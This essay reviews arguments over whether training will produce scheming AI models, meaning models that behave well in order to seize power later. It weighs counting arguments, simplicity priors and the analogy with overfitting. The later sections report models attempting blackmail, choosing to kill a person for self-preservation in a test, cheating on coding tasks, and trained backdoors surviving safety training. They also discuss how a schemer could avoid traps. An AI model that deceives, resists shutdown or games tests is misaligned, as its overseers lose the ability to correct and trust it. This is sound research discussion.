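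Suppose Bob is eating out tonight in a city with 100 Chinese restaurants, ten Mexican and ten Thai. If he is equally likely to choose any restaurant, there is an 83% chance that he eats Chinese food. If he is equally likely to choose any of the three cuisines, the chance is 33%. Carlsmith is inclined to spread probability over cuisines when he doesn't know Bob's tastes, though he doesn't think the number of restaurants is irrelevant.

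He therefore gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still get a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training won't select it. He wouldn't say the same about a model that behaves well because it wants the staff who built it to get pay rises, since that requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and wonders whether he finds it persuasive partly because people around him take scheming seriously.

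Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25%. This is the probability that a model does well in training in substantial part in order to gain power later. The estimate is for a model that developers trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks, and that is somewhat better than humans, consistently pursues goals and understands its own situation. He expects the risk to be lower with shorter tasks and higher with more powerful models.

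He reaches 25% by balancing two reactions: goals that would lead to scheming seem alarmingly common, but scheming is also a very specific explanation of why a real model does well. Giving each of the four kinds of model in the table an equal chance would also make scheming 25% likely, but that method would be hard to defend, because the same rule would give 50% if we treated "schemer" and "non-schemer" as the only two possibilities.

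### The same argument about overfitting

In their 2024 reply to Carlsmith, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the form of the strict argument to overfitting. The resulting argument is that there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalize, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select one that overfits.

The experiments on overfitting showed that this conclusion is often false, so Belrose and Pope reject this form of argument. Counting functions also wrongly implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions that overfit. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse, if developers scale the training settings to match.

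Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference. The principle works for coins and dice, they say, because people design them that way. It fails even for a die if we divide the possibilities differently. If a die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would often rest on a corner. We could also divide the possibilities into just two, that an event happens or that it doesn't, and so give any event a 50% chance.

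They think the hazy argument relies on the same principle, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. Without it, they see very little reason to worry, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

The comparison refutes the step from a count of functions to a probability. But it doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, because without the principle of indifference the count gives no probability, high or low. Carlsmith also describes two arguments for scheming based on the path training takes, and he denies that they are merely restatements of the counting argument. In one, a model picks up an ambitious long-term goal early in training, before it understands its situation. In the other, the easiest way for training to raise the model's reward is to turn it into a schemer.

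Another limitation is that an overfitted network fails on new examples, while a schemer would do well on them. Evidence that trained networks generalize therefore counts against overfitting, but it doesn't distinguish schemers from non-schemers unless the examples include a real chance to seize power.

In his reply, Carlsmith says it may have been reasonable to expect overfitting before the evidence came in. He returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food on Saturday. Suppose they then learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have wrongly favored the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't see why that should change anyone's mind about what Bob ate on Saturday.

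He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems right to give each resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the situation to be random.

The weak point in Carlsmith's reply is that golf and dinner involve different tastes, whereas overfitting and scheming both depend on the biases of the same training methods. He accepts that generalization could be evidence against scheming if someone identified the bias behind it and showed that schemers lack the property it favours. A bias towards simple functions is the main candidate, but it might favour schemers. Saying that training favours models that behave consistently isn't enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal before and after its developers lose control of it.

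A reader of the essay made a different complaint, that the comparison uses a problem researchers have already solved. Early attempts at training networks probably did overfit, and the methods that prevent it took a lot of work to find. Their eventual success doesn't show that it was unreasonable to expect the problem.

Peleg and Hein's experiments partly support this complaint. Trained networks did better with standard starting weights, so skilful choices matter. But even random networks that fit the training images did far better on new images than the count of functions predicts, and better training methods can't explain that. The complaint is more worrying for scheming, because researchers could see overfitting on a test set and keep trying until it went away, whereas a schemer would try to pass their tests.

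### Does a network have a goal to count?

A defender of the counting argument could keep a restricted version of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the variables that explain the others. If a machine sets the side length of each cube, and the volume follows from that, we should be indifferent about length and derive the probabilities for volume from it. Similarly, if a network's goal explains its behaviour, we could be indifferent among goals without being indifferent among functions, and the comparison with overfitting would fail.

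Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view and argue that it wouldn't help the counting argument anyway. They call the idea that goals come first "goal realism". On their own view, goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and it may or may not be useful to describe the network as pursuing a goal. Counting goals would then mean counting patterns of behaviour, and the overfitting objection would apply again.

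One of their reasons is that storing the goal in a separate place would make a network less efficient. A network that could pursue any goal put into it would need to keep information useless for its present task, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that task. Training a whole network for one task usually gives better results than building it from reusable parts.

They also argue that a system could contain an explicit objective and not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation, then follows the plan that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With a very large N, they expect the chosen plan to exploit the classifier's errors, for example by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect the system to choose a plan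 that involves blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because blackmail isn't among the features that made past plans look safe.

This shows that some systems with an internal objective wouldn't scheme. It provides little evidence about systems that think through the consequences of their actions. In the hospital example, the patients would still go without surgery. Belrose and Pope answer that more realistic internal search would have the same basic dynamics, but they report no experiment that tests this.

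Their last argument responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't produce frogs that aim at flies in particular, because frogs that aim at small black dots would do equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, whatever the frogs are really aiming at. Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training.

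That works as long as the situations stay the same. The two kinds of frog would behave differently in a laboratory full of black dots, and a chance to take power might be as unfamiliar to an AI system as that laboratory would be to a frog. One reader made this point about people. Evolution selected their ancestors for having descendants, but many people now choose to have few children or none.

Carlsmith answers that goals can explain behaviour in an ordinary way. For example, he might buy a plane ticket because he wants to be in New York and has worked out that flying will get him there. If AI systems plan like that, it hardly matters whether their goals are fundamental. Belrose has since said that they didn't mean to deny that some AI systems will have goals in this sense. Belrose also said that the section on goals was a fallback in case readers still accepted some form of indifference.

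Carlsmith's 25% estimate applies only to models that consistently pursue goals. Someone who doubts that training will produce such models can accept his estimate and still think scheming unlikely. If one future system in 25 met his conditions and no other system schemed, the overall rate of scheming would be 1%. That is ten times Belrose and Pope's upper figure, so this doubt alone wouldn't explain the gap between the two estimates.

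### Functions, programs and weights

Turner agrees with Belrose and Pope that a count of functions can't predict what training will produce, because it leaves out how many weight settings produce each function. He says that repairing the argument would require estimating how much of the space of weight settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions.

Until then, Turner thinks counting provides roughly no evidence that standard training of language models will produce schemers. He doesn't claim that this makes AI safe. He sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents, so his conclusion doesn't cover all the models that Carlsmith's estimate does.

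Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier presentations of the counting argument influenced Carlsmith's, says he counts programs and never meant to count functions. He gives shorter programs more weight, with each program weighted by the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If only the first n bits affect what the program does, the chance of getting them right is 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit a program needs halves its weight.

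This way of counting can predict generalization. In the seven-bit example, a simple program could return the first bit for every input. An overfitting program could instead look up its answers to the 64 held-out inputs in a stored list. There are 2⁶⁴ possible lists, but each takes 64 bits to write down, which divides the program's weight by 2⁶⁴, so the two effects cancel out. The only remaining difference is the extra instructions for using a list. If these take 20 bits, all the overfitting programs of this kind together have about a millionth of the simple program's weight.

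The same cancellation can favour scheming. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagines a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory. Most such goals would make a non-schemer perform badly in training. But a capable schemer would behave well whichever goal it got, so the bits that specify its goal can take any value. The argument then depends on whether the instructions for scheming take fewer bits than a description of the intended goal.

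| What we count | Does it predict overfitting? | Does it predict scheming? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, equally weighted | Yes, and the prediction is often false | Yes, if more functions that fit belong to schemers |
| Goals, equally weighted | It makes no prediction | Yes, if scheming is a good strategy |
| Programs, with short ones weighted more | No, if the true rule is simple | Only if scheming takes fewer bits than the intended goal |
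| Weight settings, by volume | It depends on the network and the measure | It depends on volumes that the argument doesn't supply |

Belrose objects that Hubinger's weighting isn't indifference, because it assumes that short programs are more likely. She also sees no reason for conclusions about random programs to apply to gradient descent, which works completely differently. Turner adds that the formal notation can make informal guesses about simplicity seem more credible than they are.

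Hubinger says that the formalism prevents errors in reasoning, but he concedes that it isn't strong evidence for scheming. He also agrees that researchers don't understand the space of weight settings well enough to run the argument there. Even so, his count answers Belrose and Pope by showing that someone can consistently expect networks to generalize and also worry that they will scheme.

Another defender in the same comments argues that under every measure that seems reasonable, most of the goals AI systems could end up with differ from human values. Agreement among many measures would be better evidence than a single count, but the argument then depends on which measures count as reasonable. A measure based on a very effective training method would put most of its weight on the intended goal, and nobody can exclude that measure as unreasonable without first deciding how effective training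 is.

### One aligned goal and 1,000 scheming goals

Suppose that exactly one aligned goal and 1,000 goals that lead to scheming get a high reward in training. If each goal is equally likely, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of scheming. Now suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight, and that all the scheming goals are longer than the aligned one by the same amount.

| Extra bits in each scheming goal | Odds | Probability of scheming |
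|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for scheming | 99.9% |
| 6 | About 16 to 1 for scheming | 94% |
| 10 | About even | 49% |
| 12 | About 4 to 1 for the aligned goal | 20% |

Every row has the same count of 1,000 scheming goals. Ten bits of description are enough to cancel it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Even a count of a million would take only about 20 bits to cancel.

The strength of the bias also matters. If each extra bit divided a goal's weight by 1.5 instead of 2, scheming goals that were 12 bits longer would still outweigh non-scheming goals by about 8 to 1, and the odds would be even at about 17 bits.

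Real goals also wouldn't all be the same length. Suppose 999 of the scheming goals are 20 bits longer than the aligned one, and the remaining one is three bits shorter. The long ones have a combined weight of about a thousandth of the aligned goal's, while the short one has eight times the aligned goal's weight, so scheming is favored by about 8 to 1 because of that one goal. This is close to what Carlsmith calls the simplicity argument: because so many goals can motivate scheming, at least one is likely to be simpler than any goal a non-schemer could have.

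He doubts that this advantage is large. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. But if each extra bit made a goal half as likely, a 50-bit difference would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Whether a goal's simplicity matters therefore depends on how strongly training favours goals that take fewer bits to specify, and neither the number of possible goals nor the size of the model is enough to determine that.

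Carlsmith also thinks the simplicity argument leads to odd predictions. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model might end up with it even though nothing in its training involved hydrogen.

However simple their goals are, schemers also have to work out that behaving well serves those goals and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith imagines a network that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of them, the extra reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably uses more resources than a simpler goal saves, although he calls this a toy calculation. It compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, and training may not weight the two equally.

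If scheming does lower a model's reward, training can select against it even when scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of goals that remain. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Even if each step removed only 1% of the scheming goals and none of the others, about 6,900 steps would leave equal numbers of both.

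But if schemers and non-schemers got the same reward, training wouldn't favour either, and the odds would stay at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 however long training ran. The number of possible goals matters much less than whether training puts schemers at any disadvantage. Carlsmith says developers could increase that disadvantage by giving models less time to think, or by making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps. He also warns that if training tolerates small inefficiencies, a disadvantage this small might make no difference.

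### "Many ways to perform well in training"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, they ask why an AI system would pursue anything other than what its developers trained it to pursue, and answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

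Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote a longer version of the argument, in which many possible goals could lead an AI system to enjoy playing a friendly role in some situations, and most of those goals would have terrible results if a powerful system pursued them hard. The book also calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature system's preferences will match ours, however its developers trained it.

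"Many" goals need not be a majority, while "vanishingly unlikely" implies that nearly all the probability lies on goals the developers did not intend. To get from the first claim to the second, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that training barely favours the intended goals. They offer an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who love ice cream. Nobody could easily have predicted that taste, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to surprise their developers in the same way.

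Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, object that evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think a better comparison is a child's upbringing, which predicts fairly well what the child will come to value. A child who grows up among people who consider it wrong to lend money at interest will usually think so too.

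They also compare the counting argument to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that plan seriously without specific evidence. The comparison shows that listing possible motives isn't enough to justify suspicion. But we dismiss the poisoning because we know a great deal about what colleagues usually want, and the two sides disagree about whether we know as much about AI systems.

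A commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope tests the claim about "many ways" against a coin game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Langosco and colleagues (2023) found that the agent stopped making this mistake if they moved the coin to a random place in a couple of percent of the training episodes. At 2%, a run of 100,000 episodes would include 2,000 with the coin moved. An astronomical number of strange goals would still fit every episode. Simply counting these goals would lead us to predict that the agent would learn one, but it learned to go to the coin.

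This is good evidence that a small change in the training data can change which goal an agent learns, and that the agent tends to learn a natural goal rather than a random one that fits the data. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the coin game's agents were far too simple to reason about their own training. Another commenter also points out that a schemer would fetch the coin wherever the researchers put it, so random placement wouldn't expose its real goal.

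Placing the coin randomly could still help if it were done early enough in training. Before a model understands that its developers are training it, it has no reason to hide its goal, and training will penalize the goal whenever it reduces reward. Carlsmith therefore suggests concentrating on this period, with tests designed to bring out bad goals. If a model learns to value the coin before it learns to scheme, it may never have a goal that would give it a reason to scheme.

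### What trained models have done

Yudkowsky and Soares also list evidence from real models, most of it from 2025. According to Barnett and colleagues, their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. They also cite antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok, flattery by ChatGPT after an update, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases fit the theory that AI systems have alien drives.

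Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and distinctly human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but human motives can be dangerous too, particularly in a system with far more power than any person.

The cases show that developers sometimes get behaviour they don't want, but they vary as evidence of scheming. The invented scenario suggests that some models will harm people to protect themselves if the situation seems to call for it, but researchers built the scenario to test for this. Cheating on coding tasks looks more like reward seeking, since it can earn a reward without any plan for later. A careful schemer would avoid misbehaving where its developers could see it. None of the six cases provides an estimate of how often ordinary training produces schemers.

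The experiments by Betley and colleagues, published in 2025 and extended in 2026, provide more evidence about the selection process. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned only when users in the training examples gave no innocent reason for wanting the code. The framing of the examples can explain why the two versions turned out differently, but the number of possible goals can't, because both came from the same original model. The result also supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect, because developers who trained a model on flawed code might not expect it to recommend enslaving humanity.

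Hubinger relies on an earlier experiment, Sleeper Agents (2024), in which he and his colleagues trained models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, then gave them standard safety training. The deceptive reasoning survived in large models but tended to disappear in small ones. He calls this the strongest evidence available at the time on whether training removes deception. Turner replies that the experiment didn't test deception that a model works out for itself to serve some other goal, and that training probably affects that kind very differently from deception that researchers trained in. The experiment is evidence about whether scheming would last once it had started, not about how often training would start it.

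Barnett and colleagues put more weight on everyday use. They wrote in November 2025 that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. This is evidence against schemers that act carelessly or often. It can't be evidence against a schemer that waits for an opportunity it hasn't yet had, because that schemer and an honest model would both behave well until then.

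Researchers can create opportunities, however, by setting traps that look like real chances to escape. If a schemer would fall for one trap in 20, and each trap were an independent test, 100 traps would catch it more than 99% of the time. But traps are often alike, and a model that recognized one might recognize the rest, so avoiding all 100 could be little more evidence against scheming than avoiding one.
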